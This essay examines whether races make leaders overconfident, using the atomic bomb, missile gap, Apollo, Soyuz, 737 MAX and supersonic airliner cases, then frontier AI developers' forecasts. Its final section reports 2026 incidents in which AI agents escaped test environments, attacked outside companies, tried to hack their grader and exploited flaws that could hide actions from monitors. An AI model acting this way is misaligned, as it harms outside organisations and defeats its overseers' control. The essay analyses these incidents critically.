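Both were wrong, since the first American test took place in July 1945 and Germany never had more than a small research programme. Belfield dates Germany's decision not to pursue a bomb to June 1942, when the armaments minister, Albert Speer, heard that building one would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of materials and workers. Many historians place the real decision a few months earlier, when the German army gave up control of the research.

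Anyone who gave the United States an even chance of beating Germany was therefore almost 50 percentage points underconfident about winning. But Bush was too optimistic about the American schedule. Underestimating how hard it was to build a bomb could explain both mistakes, since it would make both countries seem closer to having one.

The German scientists made the opposite mistake and overestimated their position. In 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, at first refused to believe it. Several of them had assumed that they were ahead of the Americans. This is only one pair of programmes, but the overconfident scientists were the ones who didn't fear a rival, which is the reverse of what one would expect if a close rival made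 people surer of winning.

### After Germany dropped out

In Strasbourg in November 1944, an American mission following the Allied armies found German scientists' papers showing that Germany had no atomic bomb. British intelligence had reached much the same view by early 1944, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted stronger proof.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that he began to doubt its purpose in March 1944, when Groves said over dinner that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat also reasoned that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were unlikely to build one first. He took into account that a task his own side found hard was also hard for its rival, which people facing a hard quiz often forget. He still stayed for months because,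 as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail. Belfield quotes a claim that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he revealed his reasons. By Rotblat's account, security officers had a file that falsely accused him of being a spy. He showed that parts of it were fabricated, but they still insisted he keep quiet, and he agreed to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

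Rotblat says that the colleagues who shared his misgivings most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the theory was right. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. But he thought that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

Robert Wilson, who led a physics division at Los Alamos, said decades later in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he couldn't understand why he hadn't left when Germany was defeated. He said the idea of leaving hadn't come up because everyone's life was directed towards one thing. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, testified in 1954 that they had never worked harder to speed up the work than after Germany surrendered.

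This sounds much like an implemental mindset, because people had stopped asking whether to build the bomb and didn't start again when their original reason disappeared. However, the war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, and none of these accounts shows that anyone became more confident about winning or safety. They suggest that planning can make people persist with a project without making them overconfident.

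Critics can also judge the project's founders too harshly. Readers of Belfield's essay objected that the scientists of 1939 couldn't have known that Germany would give up, and that a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. Belfield agreed that starting the project was defensible. If a careful adviser in 1941 had put the chance of a German bomb at 10 per cent, an American programme could have been justified, and Germany's failure to build one wouldn't have proved the adviser wrong. The stronger criticism is that the Americans learned so late that they were alone in the race, and that the news changed so little.

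### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the sea and destroy all life on Earth. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't happen, but Oppenheimer took the problem seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell Compton.

Compton later wrote that they agreed to abandon the bomb unless the calculations firmly ruled out the danger, because even Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, he said he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability.

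If Compton remembered correctly, he was willing to lose the race that summer even though he thought Germany might be a year ahead. So he greatly overestimated Germany without becoming careless about this danger. But he was recalling events many years later and had reason to make himself sound responsible.

In a report completed in 1946, Teller and two colleagues explained why a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. For a reaction to spread, burning nitrogen would have to release energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away, and they calculated that it never would. This better argument made the physicists more confident. But they also called for further work because the problem was complicated and the experimental evidence was thin, and by then the United States had already exploded five bombs.

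Manhattan Project scientists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but similar reasoning failed in 1954. American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to produce an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. It produced 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died that year. The Soviet Union was a close rival by then, but the mistake was about nuclear physics, and the scientists might have made it without any competition.

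### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October the Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik. A month later, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 working ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if it hurried. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

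The Air Force's estimate of 500 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) came from an earlier scare about bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American observers counted 28 new long-range bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, that the factory built them in batches of ten, and that the Soviets would want about 500 to attack the United States. CIA economists then noticed that the last digits of the tail numbers never went above four, so the factory was probably building the bombers in batches of five. The large bomber fleet never appeared. Kaplan writes that the Air Force kept the figure of 500 but applied it to ICBMs instead.

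By August 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. An executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas missile, knew from experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. Since he was sure that the Soviets were about to deploy a hundred ICBMs, he concluded that the CIA was missing most of the Soviet tests. The CIA eventually concluded that the deployment forecast was wrong.

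Finding no missiles should also have lowered people's estimates, but by less if they thought the Soviets could hide missiles well. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that there are 20 launch sites or none, and photographs cover a random tenth of the possible locations. If there are 20 sites, the chance of photographing none of them is about 12 per cent. After seeing none, she should lower her probability that the sites exist from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. But if she thinks the Soviets can disguise nine sites in ten, she should lower it only to about 45 per cent. Some Air Force intelligence officers did believe that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries.

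This table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that the Soviets turned out to have, as Bird and Bird report it:

| Date | Joint estimate, early 1960 | Air Force, early 1960 | Joint estimate, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

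Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* (Arms Control Association) puts the number of Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960 even lower, at two.

Belfield, following the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, says that a June 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four. But the table shows that the joint estimate that month was still 50 to 100. It was cut steeply in September, after satellites had photographed much more of the country. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Ellsberg recalled that the United States had about forty ICBMs at the time.

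The early estimates were too precise as well as too high. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the joint estimate of early 1960, gave a range for the number of Soviet missiles in mid-1961 whose lowest figure was 35 times the actual number. Analysts had few facts about Soviet missiles, so they based the range partly on how many the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases. In effect, they assumed that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy those bases and would build enough missiles to do it.

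Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tried to allow for uncertainty by considering attacks with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. Kaplan points out that they saw only the Air Force's figures and didn't know that the Army and Navy expected about 50 by mid-1961. Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, was so sure that war was coming that he didn't join the pension plan. His colleagues' secret information made them more certain and less accurate, because they didn't know how selective it was.

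Many people also gained from high estimates. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, Convair wanted contracts, and Democratic politicians wanted to show that President Dwight Eisenhower had neglected the country's defences. But self-interest doesn't show that an estimate is wrong. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they gained from low estimates, and theirs were the closest to the truth. The head of naval intelligence had worked on the American bomb during the war, and for years he couldn't believe that the Soviets had built one. This low opinion of them may have helped him to be nearly right about their missiles.

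The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) gave a more charitable explanation. It argued that intelligence estimates contributed to the scare but didn't cause it, and blamed the shock of Soviet successes in rockets and space. Although the CIA had its own reputation to defend, the Soviet successes it cited were real.

Meanwhile, Khrushchev was feigning confidence when he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Thielmann reports that when Khrushchev's son asked why, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than making Americans believe in Soviet power. The bluff worked, and it gave the Americans a reason to build faster. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told the CIA that the missile force was practically non-existent.

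The Americans kept building after they learned how few missiles the Soviets had, and eventually deployed 1,000 newer Minuteman missiles. The Soviets hadn't given up either. According to the September 1961 estimate, they had chosen to deploy only a few of their clumsy first missiles while they worked on a better one, whereas Belfield says they decided against a build-up in 1958. The estimate forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

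The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* says that American intelligence forecasts in the 1960s underestimated the number of Soviet launchers by about as much as earlier ones had overestimated it. So analysts don't always inflate a threat, and they may overcorrect for their last mistake.

### Fearing a rival and trusting your own precautions

The missile gap raised Americans' estimates of Soviet strength and made them less confident that they could deter an attack, not overconfident about winning. But a leader who overrates her rival can still be too sure that her own technology is safe.

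Underestimating the risk of disaster and overestimating the rival's chance of deploying first can also be more dangerous together than apart. Take the developer from the earlier example, who values a safe win at 100 and the rival deploying first at 14, and can cut her own risk of disaster to 2 per cent by waiting. Suppose the true risk of deploying now is 30 per cent, and the rival has a 10 per cent chance of deploying first if she waits. She should then deploy only if the risk is below 10.4 per cent. If her only mistake is to put the risk at 20 per cent, she will still wait. If her only mistake is to put the rival's chance at 25 per cent, she will accept a risk of up to 23 per cent, which is still below the true risk, so she will wait. If she makes both mistakes, she will deploy, because the 20 per cent risk she estimates is below the 23 per cent she will accept.

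The Air Force's response to the missile gap may be an example. American officials feared that Soviet missiles could destroy bombers on the ground, and a *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1960 warned that the Soviets could threaten the bomber bases from the beginning of 1961. Partly for this reason, the Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. On 24 January 1961 one of them broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A single switch seems to have prevented a nuclear explosion in one of the bombs. In 1969 a government weapons engineer concluded that this type of bomb hadn't been safe enough to carry on such flights.

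The Soviets had about four launchers when the bomber crashed, so the threat was far smaller than the Air Force believed. It is harder to show that the Air Force was overconfident about safety. Its commanders may have thought an accident was almost impossible, or they may have known the danger and thought a surprise attack was more likely. We can't tell which without a record of how likely they thought an accident was.

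Someone who wants a project to go ahead might also make both errors, exaggerating the rival and playing down the danger, because both help to win an argument for more money. In Tan's model, this person has a further reason to hurry if they think the rival would be less careful. But fear of a rival doesn't always make a leader careless. Compton badly overrated Germany and still took the danger of igniting the atmosphere seriously.

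### The moon race

Unlike the German bomb, the Soviet moon programme was real, although it was behind the American one. In March 1967 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets would probably try to land a cosmonaut on the Moon in 1970 or 1971, and no earlier than the second half of 1969. This slightly overrated the Soviets, whose giant moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights. President Kennedy had also promised a landing before the end of the 1960s, so it's hard to tell how much of NASA's hurry came from Soviet competition.

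On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire while rehearsing the countdown for Apollo 1. Their cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which makes many ordinary materials burn fiercely. It also contained a lot of flammable netting and Velcro, and the crew couldn't open the inward-opening hatch in time.

The official Apollo 204 Review Board concluded that the organisations responsible had failed to recognise the test as hazardous. They hadn't classed it as dangerous because there was no fuel in the rocket, and they had no proper rescue plan. They misjudged how safe the test was. If they had knowingly accepted the risk of a fire, they would probably have had firefighters and doctors ready.

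NASA had completed 16 crewed flights in pure oxygen without a fire, which may have reassured people more than it should have. If the risk of fire had been 1 in 20 on each flight, NASA would still have had a 44 per cent chance of completing all 16 without one.

In 1966 an executive at General Electric, a NASA contractor, also warned Joseph Shea, the manager of the Apollo spacecraft programme, about the danger of fire. Shea replied that NASA believed it had enough margin to stop a fire from starting but would have problems if one did. The filtering of bad news can't explain his decision, because the warning reached him and he had the power to act on it, but he underestimated the risk. Some bad news may not have reached NASA's head, James Webb, though. When a senator asked him after the fire about an internal review that criticised the spacecraft's main contractor, he seemed not to know about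 it.

Secrecy between the rivals probably made things worse. In 1961, a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. The Soviet Union didn't disclose his death until the 1980s. NASA already knew from fires in its own test chambers that oxygen was dangerous, but Bondarenko's death might have been harder to overlook.

Three months after the Apollo fire, the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in the first crewed flight of the Soyuz spacecraft. All three earlier uncrewed tests had gone seriously wrong. The Soviets hadn't put anyone in space for two years, during which the Americans had flown ten crewed missions. In orbit, one of the spacecraft's solar panels failed to open, and controllers called Komarov back early. The main parachute then stuck in its container, and the spacecraft hit the ground at high speed.

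General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of training the cosmonauts, kept a private diary. Shortly before the launch, he wrote that he lacked the confidence he had felt before earlier flights, but had no strong enough reason to object. Studies of overconfidence usually lack this kind of evidence, in which a senior official recorded just before an irreversible step that his confidence had fallen, and had no reason to bluff.

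According to a well-known story, engineers listed 203 faults in the spacecraft, and officials suppressed the list when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin tried to get it to the Soviet leadership. The story rests mainly on the recollections of a former security officer, and historians of the Soviet space programme doubt it. Kamanin's diary suggests, less dramatically, that people had doubts and launched anyway.

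After these deaths, neither country launched another crew for about a year and a half. NASA replaced the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the cabin air mixture used during launch. Both countries slowed down despite the race, perhaps because each could see that the other had stopped too.

NASA took another large risk in December 1968, when it sent the crew of Apollo 8 around the Moon. The rocket had never carried people, and it had suffered engine failures and violent shaking on its previous flight. NASA changed the mission to a lunar flight mainly because its lunar lander was late, but reports that the Soviets might soon send their own crew added to the pressure. Chris Kraft, one of NASA's directors, reportedly told the commander's wife that her husband had about a fifty-fifty chance of coming home. If he meant it, at least one senior official thought the risk was very high.

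NASA wasn't always overconfident. According to later accounts, an early calculation by General Electric gave less than a 5 per cent chance of landing a crew on the Moon and bringing it back. NASA's administrator, James Webb, wouldn't let anyone publish it. The estimate turned out to be far too pessimistic, as six of the seven missions that set out to land did so, and all seven crews came home.

### The 737 MAX

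In December 2010 the European aircraft maker Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. Its American rival, Boeing, had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. A few weeks later, Boeing instead launched the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design. Boeing was right that Airbus was ahead, and Airbus stayed ahead. The A320neo entered service in January 2016, more than a year before the MAX.

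The MAX's larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the airflow each time it activated. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

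A committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation in September 2020. It found evidence of several kinds of failure:

- Misjudged safety: Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. It gave MCAS much more power to move the tail in 2016 but kept the single sensor.
- Suppressed warnings: in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but the company didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2018 a factory manager, Ed Pierson, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes, and they didn't.
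- Accepted risk: after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software.

The FAA's estimate may have been far too low. It assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for several decades. At the crash rate it implied, the roughly 300 aircraft flying between the accidents would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of another crash in those four months. As with Challenger, one accident is strong evidence against such a low estimate. The FAA knowingly accepted a risk that it had probably underestimated.

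Boeing had financial reasons to want MCAS to seem minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, after his lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat.

Boeing's concealment from the FAA doesn't show what its leaders believed. An employee can mislead the FAA because she knows a system is dangerous, or because she is sure it's safe and thinks training pilots on it is a waste of money. The second explanation seems more likely for most of Boeing's staff, since few people would knowingly let a dangerous aircraft ruin their company. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than 20 billion dollars.

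There is little sign that Boeing's engineers became surer of their safety estimates when Airbus moved ahead. The standard assumption about how fast pilots respond was older than the A320neo. Competition led Boeing to update an old aircraft, hurry and avoid new training, which made that assumption more dangerous. Boeing could therefore have become overconfident without anyone raising an estimate, like the company director who cuts her precautions and still believes that a safe launch is 90 per cent likely.

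### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 the airline Pan Am took options to buy Concorde, a faster-than-sound airliner that Britain and France were developing. The next day, as the Europeans seemed to be pulling ahead, President Kennedy announced that the United States would join the race and build its own.

By 1971 Boeing was behind its foreign rivals in the race to build a supersonic airliner. Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 had both flown, while Boeing was still building prototypes. Supporters of the American project warned that without it the United States would lose jobs, exports and its lead in aviation. Opponents objected to the cost and the sonic booms, and some scientists feared that exhaust gases would damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the project's funding, although the government had already spent nearly a billion dollars on it.

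The supporters were right that the rivals were close, but they overestimated demand for supersonic airliners. The government expected airlines to buy about 500 American supersonic aircraft. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months.

In this case, the people carrying out the plan didn't make the final decision. Congress could still ask whether the country should have the aircraft at all, long after Boeing had moved on to how to build it. This is what Johnson and Tierney's advice to keep sceptics involved would look like in practice. It was fortunate that the president's staff weren't the only people with a say, because the White House had received an expert report in 1969 recommending cancelling the project and kept the report secret until after the vote.

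The United States also had less to lose by holding back than it would have had with an atomic bomb. If the Europeans succeeded, Americans could still buy tickets on Concorde. The United States could also reduce what its rivals stood to gain, and did so in 1973 by banning civil aircraft from flying supersonically over its land. A government that feared a German bomb had no such options. The case shows that a country can drop out of a race when a rival is ahead, but most members of Congress were probably thinking more about money and noise than about a catastrophe.

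### Choosing cases by their disasters

Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and the 737 MAX are famous because people died. If we study only cases like these, we will overestimate how often competition leads to overconfidence and then to disaster. Apollo 8 was also rushed and very risky, but people remember it as a triumph. Airbus's A320neo was in the same race as the 737 MAX but had no comparable disaster.

Investigations make the problem worse by focusing on disasters. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress obtained Boeing's internal emails and found employees' warnings in them, but nobody has published Airbus's emails from the same years. Suppose managers ignore a serious warning in each of 200 hurried projects, and 20 of the projects end in disaster for unrelated reasons. Investigators who look only at those 20 will find an ignored warning in every one and wrongly conclude that ignoring warnings caused the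 disasters.

Choosing cases by how wrong people were about the rival has a similar effect. Belfield lists other races that rested on a mistake, including the bomber scare and the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s, which grew partly because Soviet leaders wrongly believed that the Americans were secretly continuing theirs. But he also mentions that the Americans expected the Soviets to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it took them four years. One reader pointed out that the essay's conclusions ignored cases like this. Belfield replied that he had only wanted to give people two memorable examples to check themselves against, not to show which mistake was more common.

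As with wars, a fairer study would start with every case in which officials believed they were in a race, whatever happened next. That would be difficult, because successful and abandoned projects prompt fewer investigations. The cases here include some of the best-documented technology projects in history, but only Kamanin's diary directly compares someone's confidence before a launch with what it had been earlier.

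## What frontier AI developers have estimated, said and done

Leaders of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many claims about who will be ahead, what AI will be able to do by a given date, and how likely it is to cause a disaster. They made these claims in sources including private emails, interviews, essays and a share prospectus. The leaders attached no probability to most of them, and hardly any leader has answered the same question twice.

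### Who will be ahead

The most precise private estimate of winning was far too low. In December 2018 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board earlier that year, emailed its leaders that their chance of mattering next to Google and its subsidiary DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%", unless OpenAI's execution and resources changed dramatically. Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google had to hurry to catch up.

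Musk may have been less wrong than he looks, because Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, which arguably met his condition. He also had a reason to tell OpenAI's leaders that they couldn't succeed alone, since he had proposed earlier in 2018 that his car company, Tesla, take OpenAI over.

OpenAI's founders were thinking about relative safety from the start. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each believe they are the safest of the three, at least two are wrong, and by Tan's formula each has an extra reason to hurry.

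Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes close to stating such a belief. He writes that Anthropic's founders thought the company could lower the overall risk from AI by existing. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He argues that Anthropic's example pushes rivals to adopt better practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. This could be true even if Anthropic is no safer than anyone else today. But he also says that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, which gives Anthropic a safety argument for trying to win.

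Recent statements about winning have been modest. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the same essay, reports Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

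However, a prospectus is poor evidence of how confident a company is, because companies can be sued for leaving out a risk and their lawyers therefore have a strong reason to include it. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, and none of the warnings it reports includes a probability.

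### What AI would be able to do, and when

Forecasts with dates are easier to check. The table shows five well-known ones:

| Forecast | Who and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Musk, April 2024 | No system clearly met this by April 2026 |
| AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Amodei, March 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
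| "Powerful AI", able to match Nobel prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Still open |
| Systems that can work out new ideas, likely in 2026 | Altman, June 2025 | OpenAI reported a major mathematical proof in September 2026 |
| An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI said it had met the goal that month |

Amodei's forecast about code was too optimistic about timing. In the autumn of 2025 he said it had come true within Anthropic, but the company's figure for the following May was only somewhat above 80 per cent, and Anthropic probably uses AI for programming more than most companies do. He was wrong by perhaps a year, but he had predicted a very large change that many programmers thought absurd.

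Altman's forecast that AI would produce new insights did better. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. If the proof holds up, it easily meets the forecast, but the forecast was vague enough that a much smaller result would have met it too.

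OpenAI itself judged whether it had built the research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Whether the system qualifies as an intern depends on how much help an intern is expected to need. When Altman announced the goal, he said OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach it. If someone gives a goal a 50 per cent chance and then reaches it, that result shows neither overconfidence nor much skill at forecasting.

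Outsiders have sometimes made larger errors in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with good forecasting records) and AI specialists how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the specialists at 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025.

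Five famous forecasts suggest that developers' optimism about capabilities has often been wrong by a year or two rather than by decades. They can't show whether developers are overconfident in general, since people remember bold claims better than cautious ones. The size of the error matters for safety because a developer that correctly judges how fast AI is improving, but overestimates how fast safety research is improving, will have less time than it expects.

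In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. It said it was optimistic, though success wasn't guaranteed. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. In September 2026, with ten months of the four years left, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had made enough progress on monitoring and alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) to keep going responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's forecast looks overoptimistic, though it assumed the company would keep the team going.

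### How dangerous they think AI is

Many of the people closest to the AI race say AI is unsafe, though one would expect them to call it safe if racing made leaders overconfident about safety.

Amodei told an interviewer in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. In 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and in early 2025 he put it at 20 per cent. In September 2026, according to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

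These are the closest thing to repeated estimates from the same people, and they didn't fall as competition grew. But two or three rough figures given in conversation are weak evidence of a trend. Amodei's two answers also concern slightly different disasters, and AI improved so much between them that an unbiased person might have raised the estimate much more.

By November 2026 Amodei was stressing how far people could reduce the danger. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. This sounds much more confident than 25 per cent, but the two are compatible. Suppose he thinks the risk is 2 per cent if people make the right choices and 40 per cent if they don't, and that there is a 40 per cent chance that they will. His overall estimate is then

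0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 40 = 24.8 per cent

The new claim can still be overconfident. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disputes it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that nobody is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei had said in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Greatly reducing the risk and making it very small are different standards, but the two men clearly disagree about how hard the problem is. Psychologists would expect most people to overrate their own work on a problem this hard, which is a reason to lean towards Lifland's view, though he may be overrating the difficulty.

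AI researchers generally give lower figures than Amodei or Musk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, but estimates varied widely. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of extinction from AI this century well below 1 per cent, but they also gave the mathematical olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance.

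None of these groups is a neutral benchmark. Only about one in seven researchers invited to the 2023 survey replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. People often choose to work on AI safety because they think AI is dangerous. A developer's staff can also become more optimistic on average, without anyone changing their mind, when the most worried employees resign. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, and Axios quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

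Financial incentives can distort the estimates in either direction. A company that calls its product dangerous is also saying that it is powerful, which may please investors. Strict rules may also favor large companies that can afford to comply over small ones that can't. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes this objection to Amodei's proposals, according to Freedom Bunker. But a company selling software to hospitals and banks has a reason to make it sound safe.

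Almost all of these figures concern AI as a whole, which is their biggest limitation. A chief executive can put the chance of disaster at 25 per cent and believe that nearly all of the risk comes from other companies. No frontier developer seems to have published the probability that its own next model will cause a catastrophe. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will judge correctly. It didn't say how often it expects to be wrong.

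### Tests that reached the outside world

Developers test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, in environments meant to be isolated. Several of these environments failed in 2026, which gives a rare chance to compare an assumption about safety with what happened.

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei says they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not realise its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back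 to April.

In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its defences. They found that unknown software flaws, together with mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, let agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's account quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to do this without its monitors detecting them. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

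Ordinary error explains part of this. Engineers often misconfigure computers, and a single mistake doesn't show that anyone misjudged the odds of making one.

Several failures in one year are harder to explain that way. Suppose a company runs 50 large tests a year and thinks each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching an outside system. The chance of two or more escapes in a year is then about 1 in 850. If the true chance per test were 1 in 25, two or more escapes would be more likely than not. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against the belief that escapes were extremely rare. However, the calculation treats the tests as independent, and one mistake copied across many tests could cause several escapes at once.

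Nobody has published how likely the companies thought an escape was. They behaved as if they thought the chance was low, since OpenAI learned of an attack from someone else's disclosure and Anthropic's earliest breach went unreported for about three months. A company that expected escapes would presumably have watched for them more closely. This looks like overconfidence about safety, probably because people took the word "isolated" as assurance and never asked how likely an escape was.

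The explanation that a company knowingly accepted the risk fits less well, because an escape that nobody notices for days has few benefits and better monitoring would have cost little compared with training a model. A company might still accept a small chance of an escape to run useful tests of what its models can do. It is also unclear how much the race contributed. Hurried engineers make more mistakes, but NASA underestimated the risk of pure oxygen in tests on the ground, and people trusted their laboratories too much long before AI.

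OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, having fixed the flaws it knew about. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that a review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses that affected safeguards in its live products, but they had not checked the fixes.

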